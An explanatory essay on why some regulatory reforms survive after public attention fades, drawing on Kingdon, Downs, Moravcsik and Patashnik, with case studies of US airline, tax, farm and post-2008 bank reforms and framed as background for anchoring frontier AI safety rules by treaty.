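# How regulatory reforms last after public attention fades, and whether a treaty could anchor AI safety rules

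## Policy windows and what happens after they close

Governments pass many regulatory reforms in the months after a crisis or scandal, such as a bank failure, an oil spill or a corruption case, when public attention makes it hard for opponents to resist openly. A few years later most people have stopped following the matter, but the firms, ministries and parties that the new rules burden still care a great deal. Some reforms survive this period intact and shape policy for decades. Others are repealed, or remain law while officials stop applying them. Researchers who study the durability of reforms ask why the outcomes differ so much. The question now matters for AI policy too, because since 2023 governments have begun to write safety rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few companies that build them). An international treaty is one possible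 way to make those rules last.

*Introducing reform endurance* (2023), the opening chapter of the book *Reforms that Stick*, notes that there is plenty of research on enacting reforms but very little on what happens to them afterward.

### How a window opens and closes

The standard account of how reforms pass comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published it in 1984. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews Kingdon's work and the research that grew out of it. Kingdon described three streams that run through a political system at the same time and largely independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as a problem they ought to deal with, often because of a disaster or a visibly failing programme. In the policy stream, analysts and officials draft solutions and argue about which would work. The politics stream consists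 of elections, changes of government, lobbying and swings in the public mood.

A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that a reform can pass. The proposal must be ready because the window may close before anyone can design a regulatory scheme from nothing. Kingdon called the people who push a proposal through while the window is open "policy entrepreneurs". A reform champion is a person in or near power who works to defend a reform after it has passed. One person can do both, but a policy entrepreneur mostly needs good timing, whereas a champion needs to keep some influence for years.

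A crisis does not automatically open a policy window. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's finding that a disaster's effect on the political agenda depends on whether the public already cared about the subject, whether the causes are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. An issue can also reach the agenda without becoming law, so later scholars split Kingdon's window into an agenda window, which produces a proposal, and a decision window, in which politicians adopt or drop it. Vetoes and party numbers matter most in the decision window.

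According to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, which condenses Kingdon's book, a window can close when the problem seems fixed, people decide the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or no single proposal wins out. Passing a law can itself make a problem seem fixed, so public pressure may drop just as regulators begin to write the detailed rules and the affected firms begin to negotiate over them.

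Anti-corruption work provides some evidence on this. *Seizing a window of opportunity* (Guerzovich, Gattoni and Algoso, 2021) describes interviews with reformers in Guatemala, Slovakia and South Africa, where national scandals or new presidents had recently opened windows. Political possibilities in each country eventually returned to normal, sometimes after real gains and sometimes after reformers had lost momentum and grown cynical. The paper warns that fewer people keep working on a reform once the excitement has gone, and that those who do are often on their own. But it did not study the tapering phase itself, which matters most for durability.

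### The issue-attention cycle

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of why the excitement goes. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that American public attention to most major domestic problems follows an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages, which almost always come in the same order:

1. The pre-problem stage. A bad condition exists and alarms some experts or interest groups, but the wider public has not noticed it. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be when the public takes an interest.
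2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events make people suddenly afraid of the problem and, at the same time, confident that society can solve it quickly.
3. Realising the cost of significant progress. People learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and real sacrifices, in part because the problem arises from arrangements that benefit many of them. Cars cause smog and congestion, and millions of people want to go on driving.
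4. Gradual decline of intense public interest. Some people grow discouraged, others feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others are simply bored. By then another issue is usually entering its own stage of alarmed discovery.
5. The post-problem stage. The issue sits at the edge of public concern, with occasional revivals.

Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle. These tend to hurt a minority of the population, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack (or have lost) the drama that would keep them in the news.

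The post-problem stage is the most relevant to durability. He observed that the institutions and programmes governments create while the public is enthusiastic "almost always persist" and often have some impact after attention has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an agency of the American "War on Poverty". In 1972 it still existed and many of its programmes were working, but it had far less money than it needed to reduce poverty decisively.

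Downs relied on his own observation. Thirteen years later, the political scientists Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested his idea in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* by coding 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the American federal government founded, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Activity then fell, but not to its old level. Across five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, it averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. That fits Downs's view that a burst of attention has lasting effects.

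The organisations that a policy window leaves behind often change form, however. Governments more commonly replaced an organisation than kept it as it was or closed it outright. In commerce, where the New Deal created many agencies, replacements made up 38 per cent of recorded events in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. A replacement can strengthen a programme or weaken it, and a count of organisations does not show which happened. Peters and Hogwood concede that agencies sometimes change while policy stays the same, and that policy sometimes changes while agencies stay the same.

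They also found that Downs never made clear whether the public notices the cost of a solution before or after the law passes. If people notice it before, the reform may never pass. If they notice it afterwards, their earlier enthusiasm has already produced agencies with staff, budgets and clients, which do not dissolve when interest declines. Reformers therefore gain an advantage by passing a law before its cost becomes obvious, though opponents will then have good reason to attack the law itself.

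### What it means for a reform to last

Durability is how far a reform keeps its legal force, enforcement and effect over time. Each can fail separately. A reform survives legally if its statute, treaty or agency still has force. Enforcement continues if officials still inspect, prosecute and fine. The effect continues if the harm the reform was meant to reduce stays lower than it would have been without it. Effect is by far the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the reform.

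In an August 2026 brief for Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, Iva Parvanova reviewed evidence on which anti-corruption reforms last. She separates "policy sustainability", whether the institution, law or programme itself survives, from "impact sustainability", whether its impact on corruption persists once support for it ends. Most of the evaluations she reviewed use the two ideas interchangeably. Survival and impact usually go together, since the impact continues because the institution keeps working, but she found exceptions. Some institutions survive but no longer achieve anything, and some changes in people's values and norms outlast the body that brought them about. In much of this evidence, enforcement links survival to impact. Among the types of reform in the review, audits backed by credible enforcement had the most consistent impact.

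A legislature can repeal a reform, or the reform can erode, which means that it weakens without being repealed. A government can delay it by postponing the date on which duties begin or by never issuing the detailed rules that the statute requires. Lawmakers or regulators can grant exemptions until the rule covers few of the firms it was written for. A budget committee can cut the agency's funding, which leaves the duties in place without inspectors to check compliance. Officials can also decline to enforce the rules. Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees, tends to lead to exemptions and non-enforcement. Erosion rarely produces a vote that newspapers can report, so it is easier when few people are watching.

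A reform can change without being weakened. *Conceptualising reform endurance* (2023), another chapter of *Reforms that Stick*, treats endurance as a mix of preservation and adaptation. A rule whose text never changes can lose its effect as the industry develops, and an amendment may restore it. The test of an amendment is therefore whether the amended rule still serves its purpose.

A rule's durability also doesn't show that it is good. A bad rule can last, sometimes for the same reason it is bad. For example, a subsidy or licensing scheme that enriches a small, well-organised group gives that group a strong reason to defend it. A reform may also disappear because it was a mistake and a government corrected it.

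### Champions, consensus and outside commitments

Three kinds of support recur in explanations of why reforms last. They are a reform champion, broad consensus among the parties and groups that could otherwise reverse the reform, and an external anchor, which is a commitment to outsiders that makes a domestic rule harder to reverse.

In Parvanova's review, reforms backed by a broad coalition outlasted those that rested on a single champion or a narrow base of popular support, provided the coalition included people with power to act, such as judges, legislators and auditors. Reforms that created new groups with a material stake in their survival also lasted longer. Political scientists call this process policy feedback, in which a reform changes interests and organisations that then defend or attack it. This idea is central to Eric Patashnik's study of American reforms. A champion can lose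 an election, retire or change posts, but a group that earns its living under the new rules has a lasting reason to defend them.

Practitioners place more weight on individuals and foreign help. *7 ways to keep the momentum behind anti-corruption reforms* (2022), which the anti-corruption research centre U4 based on a discussion with two specialists on eastern Europe, recommends directly supporting important domestic champions of reform. It credits Ukrainian civil society with keeping reform going when political will began to stall, and foreign partners with moving quickly to stop attacks on judicial reform. But it warns that outsiders cannot drive sustainable reform. Its advice comes from experience rather than a comparison of cases, and it leaves open how much an external anchor can do where domestic support is weak.

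### Binding successors from abroad

A commitment to outsiders limits what a government can do, and the most influential explanation of why governments accept such limits comes from the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik. In *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (2000), he argued that governments make international commitments in order to bind their successors at home.

A government that delegates authority to an international court gives up some freedom of action, a loss Moravcsik calls the sovereignty cost. In return, if its opponents later take office, a court they do not control will make it harder for them to undo what the government has done. Delegation is attractive when this reduction in political uncertainty is worth more than the lost freedom. New democracies, which have real reason to fear a return of dictatorship, should therefore want binding human rights courts most. Dictatorships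 should oppose such courts. Old and secure democracies should oppose them too, because they would lose freedom of action and gain little stability.

Moravcsik tested this on the negotiations in 1949 and 1950 over the European Convention on Human Rights. He looked at two questions that decided whether the convention could be enforced: whether every member had to accept the court's jurisdiction, and whether individuals could bring cases against their own government. Austria, France, Italy, Iceland, Ireland and West Germany, all new or restored democracies, supported making both mandatory. Belgium was the only long-established democracy to do so, and only after some hesitation. Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden opposed one or both, Luxembourg opposed or abstained, and Greece and Turkey, where democracy was shaky, were also against. If powerful democracies had been imposing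 their values on weaker states, Britain should have led the supporters.

British records show that officials fought the convention because they saw no domestic danger for it to guard against, even though they believed it matched existing British law in nearly every respect. After making the strong provisions optional, the government also sought a clause that would let any state withdraw on six months' notice, in case a future government was forced to accept the court's jurisdiction.

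The convention's supporters expected an international ruling to rouse judges, legislators and voters at home against a breach. They did not expect foreign governments to enforce the convention. An anchor of this kind depends on people at home who will respond.

Moravcsik thought that the logic extended well beyond human rights, to areas such as trade and monetary policy. He named three conditions for it: the government fears future political uncertainty at home, a consensus of foreign governments shares its position, and international cooperation gives domestic actors a reason to support the existing policy. The policy does not have to be a good one. He cited the nineteenth-century Holy Alliance, in which monarchies cooperated to hold back liberalism, as an example of the same tactic.

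Moravcsik's evidence explains why governments sign, but not whether signing constrains their successors. It also explains the founding of the European system better than its growth. European governments strengthened the system during decades when they were becoming more confident in their democracies, and Moravcsik accepts that his theory cannot be the main explanation for that. The wider evidence is mixed. Simmons's *Why Commit?* found little sign of democratic lock-in across six core United Nations human rights treaties, though she still thought lock-in was a persuasive explanation of the European case.

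### When repeal pays

A small calculation shows how the supports interact. Suppose that a government would gain G from repealing a reform. Repeal has a domestic cost K, in lost votes, angry allies and fights in parliament. If outsiders hold a commitment from the country, they may also impose a penalty L, and q is the chance that they actually do so. The government repeals if

G > K + q × L.

All the numbers below are invented.

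| Situation | G | K | q | L | Total cost K + qL | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal, penalty unlikely | 10 | 4 | 0.1 | 20 | 6 | Yes |
| Repeal, penalty as likely as not | 10 | 4 | 0.5 | 20 | 14 | No |
| Repeal, penalty unlikely, strong support at home | 10 | 9 | 0.1 | 20 | 11 | No |
| Repeal after lawful exit from the treaty | 10 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | Yes |
| Delay instead of repeal | 5 | 1 | 0.1 | 20 | 3 | Yes |

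With G at 10, K at 4 and L at 20, the break-even chance of a penalty is q = (10 − 4) / 20 = 0.3. The government repeals if it puts the chance at 0.1 and keeps the rules if it puts the chance at 0.5. A treaty with a severe penalty therefore adds very little if nobody expects other states to apply it.

Support at home can also keep a reform in place. Champions and a broad consensus raise K, and with K at 9 the reform survives even though outsiders will probably do nothing. An easy exit from the treaty makes repeal more likely. If a withdrawal clause (the part of a treaty that sets out how, and how fast, a member may leave) lets the government leave lawfully and lose only 5 in reputation, the government gains by repealing the reform even when that loss is certain. The British request for a six-month exit would have secured this kind of clause.

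A government risks even less by delaying. Delay brings only half the gain, but it angers fewer people at home, and foreign governments are less likely to punish a missed deadline than an open breach. So an anchor strong enough to prevent repeal may not prevent erosion. The formula is a simplification, because nobody can measure these quantities on one scale, and a minister who expects the penalty to fall on the next government may ignore it.

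### How to read the cases

The cases below cover American reforms of airlines, taxes and farm subsidies, bank regulation after 2008, carbon laws in Britain and Australia, courts and anti-corruption bodies in Romania, Poland and Hungary, economic reforms that governments tied to trade agreements, and the ozone and landmine treaties. The reforms differed in their supports and outcomes, which makes it possible to compare, for example, one that had a strong anchor but little domestic support with one that had strong domestic support but a weak anchor.

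The cases discussed here are not a random sample. Scholars write more about famous successes and dramatic reversals than about reforms that faded quietly, so the cases cannot show how often reforms fail. Comparing anchored reforms with unanchored ones can also mislead. If Moravcsik is right that governments look for an anchor when they fear reversal, anchored reforms start out at greater risk, and the comparison will understate what anchors do. It will overstate their effect if governments mostly sign agreements they would have kept anyway. Statistical studies of repeal and of treaties try to correct for these biases, with mixed success. A case history can at least show who tried to reverse a reform, who stopped them, and whether a foreign commitment came up in the debate. The American reforms are a useful place to begin because external anchors played little part in them, so their fate depended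 mostly on support at home.

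## Three American reforms: airlines, taxes and farm subsidies

The political scientist Eric Patashnik, in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), followed six American reforms through the years after Congress passed them. Each promised to benefit the public broadly but take something from an organised group. He concluded that a reform lasts when it changes the politics of the issue by destroying the old "policy subsystem", meaning the agency, congressional committees and interest groups that used to run the field. His cases include airline deregulation, the 1986 tax reform and the 1996 farm law, all of which passed with votes from both parties. Airline deregulation lasted, the tax reform eroded, and Congress reversed the farm law within six years.

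### Airline deregulation

From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) told American airlines which routes they could fly and what they could charge. The airlines had lobbied for the board and did well under it, according to the Cato Institute's *Deregulating the Airlines*. By the 1970s economists could show that fares were about half as high in states with little regulation. Elizabeth Bailey's *Air Transportation Deregulation* gives much of the credit for the reform to such research and to the Senate hearings that brought the issue to public notice in 1975. The economist Alfred Kahn loosened the CAB's controls while he chaired it in 1977 and 1978, and President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978.

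Kahn and Senator Edward Kennedy are the reform's best-known champions, though Peter Samuel, in *Freedom in the Skies 1979–1989*, points out that it was far from purely Democratic. John Robson chaired the CAB under the Republican president Gerald Ford. In an account quoted by the Hoover Institution, Robson said he had few opinions about airlines and took the job because the government had no money for new programmes and deregulation was already under discussion. Kahn left the board in 1978 to advise Carter on inflation, and Carter lost the 1980 election. Kennedy stayed in the Senate, but by then the reform hardly depended on him.

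One reason is that the act contained a sunset clause, which closes an agency on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The CAB shut down under this clause at the end of 1984. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), count this kind of dismantling among the most robust changes a reformer can make. An airline that wanted its protection back would have had to persuade Congress to create a new regulator.

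The industry changed as well. *How to sustain reforms*, Kelman's review of Patashnik's book, notes that competition bankrupted the carriers that had gained most from regulation. New airlines entered, and companies invested in new route systems. Under regulation, airlines had mostly flown passengers straight from origin to destination, but after deregulation they built hubs, where travellers from many cities change planes. A hub is profitable only if the airline can choose its own routes and schedules, so these investments raised the domestic cost of repealing deregulation.

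They also gave the surviving airlines something to defend, which mattered because passengers did not organise. A cheaper fare is worth too little to each traveller to justify joining a lobby. Patashnik and Zelizer think that reforms with benefits spread this thinly usually last only if they change institutions or enrich the companies that provide the service.

But hubs also made it harder for new airlines to compete. A former supporter of deregulation, writing in The American Prospect (1992), described how World Airways could fly a DC-10 between Newark and Los Angeles for up to 20 per cent less than American or United and still went out of business. The big carriers had national hub networks and could cut prices selectively against newcomers. Kahn himself cited a 1990 Department of Transportation finding that fares on routes served by the eight most concentrated hubs averaged 18.7 per cent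 higher than in similar markets. The law stayed fully in force, but the competition it was meant to bring was weaker in those cities, partly because of the same investments that made the law hard to reverse.

The hardest test of airline deregulation came after the attacks of September 2001, when several airlines were close to collapse. Congress gave the industry $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees, but it did not bring back control of fares and routes.

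### The Tax Reform Act of 1986

The 1986 act was a bargain in which Congress removed tax breaks and used the money to cut tax rates. Its main terms, and what later Congresses did to them, were as follows.

| Provision | Before 1986 | Under the act | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top individual rate | 50% | 28%, with a 33% band on some incomes below the top | 31% from 1991, 39.6% from 1993 |
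| Corporate rate | 46% | 34% | 35% from 1993 |
| Top rate on long-term capital gains | 20% | 28%, as for wages | Kept at 28% in 1990 and 1993 while rates on wages rose, then cut to 20% in 1997 |
| Interest on consumer loans | Deductible | Deduction phased out | Partly restored, for student loans in 1997 and car loans in 2025 |
| Mortgage interest and employer health insurance | Deductible or untaxed | Largely kept | Largely kept |

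The rate increases of 1990 and 1993 did disproportionate damage because a deduction saves more tax at a higher rate. A $1,000 deduction saves $280 at 28 per cent and $396 at 39.6 per cent, or 41 per cent more. Each increase therefore raised the reward for winning a new tax break, and broke the bargain with people who had given up their breaks in return for low rates.

Hardly anyone had a strong stake in keeping the code simple. Households gained a little from simplicity, and companies that had backed the reform for its low rates didn't especially care about simplicity. Every industry that lost a break had reason to ask for it back. Congress had also left its own rules for passing tax bills unchanged, and Patashnik and Zelizer note that it added no campaign finance or budget reforms that might have protected the act from lobbying. In *Reinventing Reform*, another review of Patashnik's book,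 Elaine Kamarck cites a presidential panel that counted more than 15,000 changes to the tax code by 2005. Many of them hindered or reversed parts of the 1986 law.

The Tax Foundation, a research group in Washington, lists President Reagan's Treasury secretary Don Regan, his successor James Baker and Senator Bill Bradley among the tax reform's champions. It calls the two committee chairmen, Dan Rostenkowski in the House and Bob Packwood in the Senate, reluctant heroes. According to the Tax Policy Center, Regan, Rostenkowski and Packwood in turn worked hard on the bill because each feared blame if it died while he was in charge of it. That fear ends once a bill becomes law. Reagan left office in January 1989, and Baker moved to the State Department. Reagan's vice president and successor, George H. W. Bush, then pushed for new corporate tax breaks.

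But the loss of champions cannot be the whole explanation. Rostenkowski still chaired the House tax committee in 1990 and 1993, and he helped write the rate increases of both years. Deficits were large, and he had goals besides protecting the 1986 bargain.

Some of the act's changes lasted. The corporate rate never returned to 46 per cent, and most interest on consumer loans is still not deductible. About twenty years after the act, the Tax Foundation observed that, of the major tax breaks reformers had long attacked, Congress had ended only the deduction for consumer interest.

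The tax historian Joseph Thorndike thinks the 1981 tax cuts had more lasting influence, because the 1986 act changed tax policy without changing tax politics. The 1981 law introduced indexing, which moves tax brackets up automatically with inflation. Before indexing, inflation pushed people into higher brackets and brought in extra revenue without a vote in Congress. Afterward, Congress had to vote publicly for a tax increase to get that money.

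### The 1996 farm law

The federal government had supported crop prices since the 1930s. By the early 1990s it paid farmers of the main crops the difference when prices fell below a target, and often required them to leave some land idle. The 1996 law, which supporters called Freedom to Farm, replaced this with payments set in advance, which totalled about $36 billion and declined over seven years. They did not depend on prices, and mostly did not depend on what farmers planted. Republicans had won Congress in 1994 and wanted to reduce the deficit. Crop prices were also high in 1996, so many farmers preferred guaranteed payments to price supports that would have paid them little.

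Farm prices then fell. Congress passed emergency packages of about $6 billion in 1998, $9 billion in 1999, $7 billion in 2000 and $5.5 billion in 2001, partly to cover weather losses. Direct federal payments to farmers rose from about $7 billion in 1996 to about $23 billion in 2000. In May 2002 President George W. Bush signed a farm bill that kept the fixed payments and restored payments tied to target prices. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the extra cost at about $73 billion over ten years. In 2025 Congress raised the prices at which such payments begin.

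The law's main champion, Pat Roberts of Kansas, chaired the House Agriculture Committee but moved to the Senate in January 1997, nearly two years before the first emergency package. Larry Combest of Texas chaired the committee when it wrote the 2002 bill. President Clinton had complained when he signed the 1996 law that it left farmers with too weak a safety net, so he had little reason to defend it when prices dropped. The closest thing to an external anchor was a World Trade Organization limit on the most trade-distorting American subsidies, about $19 billion a year from 2000, but it was high enough to allow the new payments.

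The farm committees, the Department of Agriculture's local offices and the crop associations all survived the reform. Congress had also only suspended the price-support statutes of 1938 and 1949, and they would have come back into force if it had passed nothing in 2002. Lawmakers therefore had to write a new bill at a time when farmers were asking for help, whereas the airline regulator closed if Congress did nothing.

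### How laws build support for themselves

Policy feedback explains much of this contrast. In a 1993 essay, the political scientist Paul Pierson distinguished two kinds of feedback. Resource effects come from the money and access a policy gives particular groups. Interpretive effects come from what people learn from the policy about the government and their own place in it. Patashnik and Zelizer build on Pierson's essay and add institutional supports, which are the agencies and powers a policy can rely on.

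Whether benefits build support for a programme depends on when they arrive as well as how large they are. Social Security, the American pension programme, began collecting payroll tax in 1937 but was not due to pay regular benefits until 1942. Meanwhile, a rival scheme for the elderly poor was already paying out and gaining popularity. Congress moved the first payments forward to 1940, made them more generous and extended them to surviving dependants. Further changes in 1950 helped to turn a vulnerable programme into the country's most popular one. Money spread too thinly builds little support. Model Cities, a 1960s plan, was meant to concentrate aid on about a dozen distressed cities, but by the time it passed, 227 congressional districts were eligible and total funding had not increased. The grants were so small that no one cared enough to save the programme.

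The GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education after the Second World War, is the standard example of an interpretive effect. Veterans who used it became more active in civic life, according to research by Suzanne Mettler that Patashnik and Zelizer cite.

The tax reform had weak effects of both kinds, since nobody gets a cheque from a simpler tax code and few people think of themselves as its beneficiaries. The farm law distributed a lot of money, but to farmers, who had also benefited from the old system. The payments kept them organised and gave them no reason to prefer the new system once prices fell.

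### When a reform provokes its opponents

A policy can also create opposition. In 1988 Congress added prescription drug and other coverage to Medicare, the health programme for the elderly, and charged richer pensioners an extra premium of up to $800. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among poorer pensioners, who stood to gain the most, and Congress repealed the law about a year after passing it.

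Patashnik and the political scientist Kent Weaver have since urged policy analysts to consider such effects before a law passes. The Watson Institute's *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability* (2020) summarises their paper, which uses the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health law, as its main case. In a 2021 interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik said one warning sign is that a policy's benefits are spread widely while its early losses fall heavily on a particular group. Airline deregulation looked much like that in 1978 and still lasted, so the warning sign is not decisive.

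Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization: Policy Feedback and Backlash in a Polarized Age*, set out a fuller theory of such resistance. Opponents need a motive, usually a loss they have suffered or expect, as well as the means to organise and an opportunity, such as a friendly committee or court. The old airlines had a motive in 1978, but bankruptcy and the end of the CAB took away much of their means and opportunity. Farmers in 1998 had a motive, strong organisations and an annual spending bill to which Congress could attach aid.

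He also collected *New York Times* articles on policy backlash from 1960 to 2019. The Watson Institute's *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* reports that countermobilisation was heightened in the 2010s, having spread from civil rights to health, trade and immigration. Newspaper coverage is an imperfect measure, since journalists may have come to use the word more often. In *Countermobilization*, a review of the book, SoRelle (2025) suspects that Patashnik's definition of backlash includes ordinary lobbying by groups that stand to lose money, and suggests keeping the term for reactions to a loss of status. On her definition, neither the tax nor the farm reversal would count.

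### How well the explanation fits

Patashnik drew his explanation partly from the cases it explains, so its fit with them is weaker evidence for it. It is easy to say afterwards that a lasting reform must have changed the politics of its field. Another reform he counted as a success, the trading system for acid rain pollution, has also done worse since the book appeared. He described it as a bargain that outlived the coalition behind it, but by 2012 court rulings and new federal rules had made its pollution permits almost worthless, though the limits on pollution stayed in place.

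The size of the original majority is a rival explanation. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, whose work Patashnik and Zelizer cite, found that Congress is more likely to amend a law that faced more opposition when it passed. The House passed the airline bill by 363 votes to 8, the final tax bill by 292 to 136 and the final farm bill by 318 to 89. The airline law's survival fits their finding, though three cases are weak evidence. A large majority also doesn't guarantee that a law will last, since the 1988 Medicare law passed overwhelmingly and lasted about a year.

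Bad luck also hurt the 1996 law. If crop prices had stayed high, Congress would have had far less reason to pay farmers extra in 1998, and the law might have lasted longer. Kamarck notes that the law did not cause the drop in prices. But any farm policy will face low prices eventually, so one that works only when prices are high is poorly designed.

How often Congress returns to a subject may be the most important difference. Congress needs revenue every year and rewrites farm policy every few years, which gives lobbyists regular chances to reopen a settled bargain, but no bill on airline fares comes up each year. Doernberg and McChesney, in *On the Accelerating Rate and Decreasing Durability of Tax Reform*, found that the pace of tax reform rose through the 1970s and 1980s, so it was already increasing before 1986.

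Airline deregulation was also easier to keep than most regulatory reforms because it removed rules, so nobody had to inspect or fine airlines to keep fares unregulated. A reform that adds duties for powerful firms needs an agency with the staff and independence to enforce them. Patashnik and Zelizer compare two agencies that were meant to fight racial discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission successfully challenged discrimination in hiring. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had support from courts and advocacy groups, but lacked the independence to withstand a backlash and failed to break up residential segregation.

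## Bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010 in response to the financial crisis. Unlike airline deregulation, the act imposed new duties on banks, and it left federal agencies to write most of the detailed rules and enforce them. Its sponsors, Senator Chris Dodd and Representative Barney Frank, chaired the committees responsible for banking. Dodd retired in January 2011 and Frank two years later.

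The law also lacked broad consensus. The House passed the final text by 237 votes to 192 and the Senate by 60 to 39. Three Republicans voted for it in each chamber. Judging by Maltzman and Shipan's evidence, a law this contested was always likely to be amended.

### What the law required

In 2008 the government had rescued several financial firms because it feared that their collapse would bring down others. Part of the response, as Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* explains, was a stricter regime for every bank with more than $50 billion in assets. The duties appear in the Federal Reserve's *Report to Congress on Implementation of Enhanced Prudential Standards*. A bank above the line had to:

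- hold more capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do;
- hold enough cash, or assets it could quickly turn into cash, to survive heavy withdrawals;
- meet stricter standards of risk management and have a risk committee;
- file a resolution plan, or "living will", explaining how a court could wind it up without a rescue;
- limit how much it could lose if any one trading partner failed;
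- undergo stress tests, which estimate its losses in an imagined severe recession.

Other parts of the law did not depend on the $50 billion threshold. The Volcker Rule barred banks from trading for their own profit, another section restricted dealing in some risky swaps, and a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over responsibility for most federal consumer lending law.

### Delay and the swaps repeal

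Congress left the agencies roughly 390 rules to write under the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. By the law's fifth anniversary, they had finished a little under two thirds, according to a count by the law firm Davis Polk. Regulators completed the Volcker Rule in December 2013, about two years late, and gave banks until 2017 to sell some of the funds it covered. The law also required a rule against bonus pay that encourages excessive risk, due in April 2011. Some of the agencies were still proposing versions in May 2024.

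Unlike delays of this kind, repealing the swaps provision required a vote, but Congress held it in a form that few people would notice. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments, for example a fixed interest rate for a variable one. The provision would have denied federal support, such as deposit insurance and emergency loans, to banks that dealt in certain swaps, so they would have had to move that business into separate companies. In December 2014 Congress repealed most of it through a clause in a $1.1 trillion spending bill, which passed the House by 219 to 206, with 57 Democrats in favour, and the Senate by 56 to 40.

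The New York Times had reported in 2013 that Citigroup's suggestions made up more than 70 of the 85 lines in an earlier House bill to the same effect. Senator Elizabeth Warren urged the House to remove the clause. But it was part of a government funding bill, so lawmakers who voted against the bill were also voting against funding the government, and President Obama signed it.

### The 2018 law

Regional banks had a reasonable complaint about the $50 billion threshold. At a U.S. Senate hearing during the 2015–2016 Congress, one speaker called it arbitrary and objected that a law aimed at Wall Street covered lenders in Birmingham, Alabama, and Cincinnati, Ohio. Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's work on regulation, had suggested in 2014 that $100 billion might be a better threshold. Frank also thought $50 billion was too low. In 2015 he joined the board of Signature Bank in New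 York, which had a stake in where the threshold was set.

In 2017 the House passed a rollback without any Democratic votes, and it died in the Senate. The Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act of 2018 was much narrower. The Congressional Record's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act* (2018) quotes its sponsor, the Republican Mike Crapo, telling colleagues that they were about to see a "rare bipartisan moment". The act passed the Senate 67 to 31 in March and the House 258 to 159 in May, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Financial Services Regulatory Reform Legislation* (2018).

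ProPublica's *Senate Vote 54* records 16 Democrats and one independent, Angus King of Maine, in favour. The Democrats were Bennet, Carper, Coons, Donnelly, Hassan, Heitkamp, Jones, Kaine, Manchin, McCaskill, Nelson, Peters, Shaheen, Stabenow, Tester and Warner. Seven of them faced re-election that November in states Donald Trump had won. In the House, 33 Democrats voted yes.

The law raised the main threshold to $250 billion in two stages. Banks below $100 billion were immediately exempted from most of the requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *S 2155 and Enhanced Regulation for Large Banks* explains that the Federal Reserve could choose to keep the requirements for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. In 2019, under Randal Quarles, its vice chair for supervision, the Federal Reserve dropped many of them in what it called a "tailoring" rule.

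| Bank's total assets | From 2010 | After the 2018 law and 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|
| $50–100 billion | Enhanced standards | Exempt from most |
| $100–250 billion | Enhanced standards | Lighter standards for most banks, with a Federal Reserve stress test every two years |
| Over $250 billion | Enhanced standards | Most standards kept, with some relief |
| The eight global giants | Strictest standards | Strictest standards |

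Raising the threshold to $100 billion seems to have corrected a crude rule. The relief for banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets was much harder to defend, and Silicon Valley Bank soon grew into that range.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. In 2015 its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked Congress to raise the threshold, arguing that the bank's business was low-risk. Between 2019 and 2021 the bank's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* notes that 94 per cent of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so most customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

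On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. Signature Bank failed two days later, and federal regulators protected every deposit at both banks to stop the panic from spreading. In a cover letter to the Federal Reserve (2023) review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, Michael Barr, who had succeeded Quarles, acknowledged that the bank's collapse had consequences for the wider financial system that the lighter rules had not taken into account.

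The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* summarises the four findings of the review, which was published that April. The bank's managers and directors had failed to manage its risks. Supervisors did not grasp how vulnerable the bank was as it grew. When they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. A shift in the Federal Reserve's supervisory policy and its response to the 2018 law had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive.

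According to the Federal Reserve, the bank would have faced full liquidity requirements, higher capital requirements and earlier stress tests under the old rules. The reviewers estimated that it would have fallen about 9 per cent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17 per cent short in February 2023. A shortfall would have given supervisors a clear breach to act on. The reviewers conceded that stricter rules might not have prevented the failure, but said they would probably have made the bank more resilient.

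### Was the law or the supervision at fault?

Some observers thought the 2018 law mattered little. The bank's main problems were interest-rate risk and dependence on a narrow group of depositors. Congressional Research Service (2023) described the argument that general rules for all banks should have caught these problems. On that view, supervisors already had the authority they needed.

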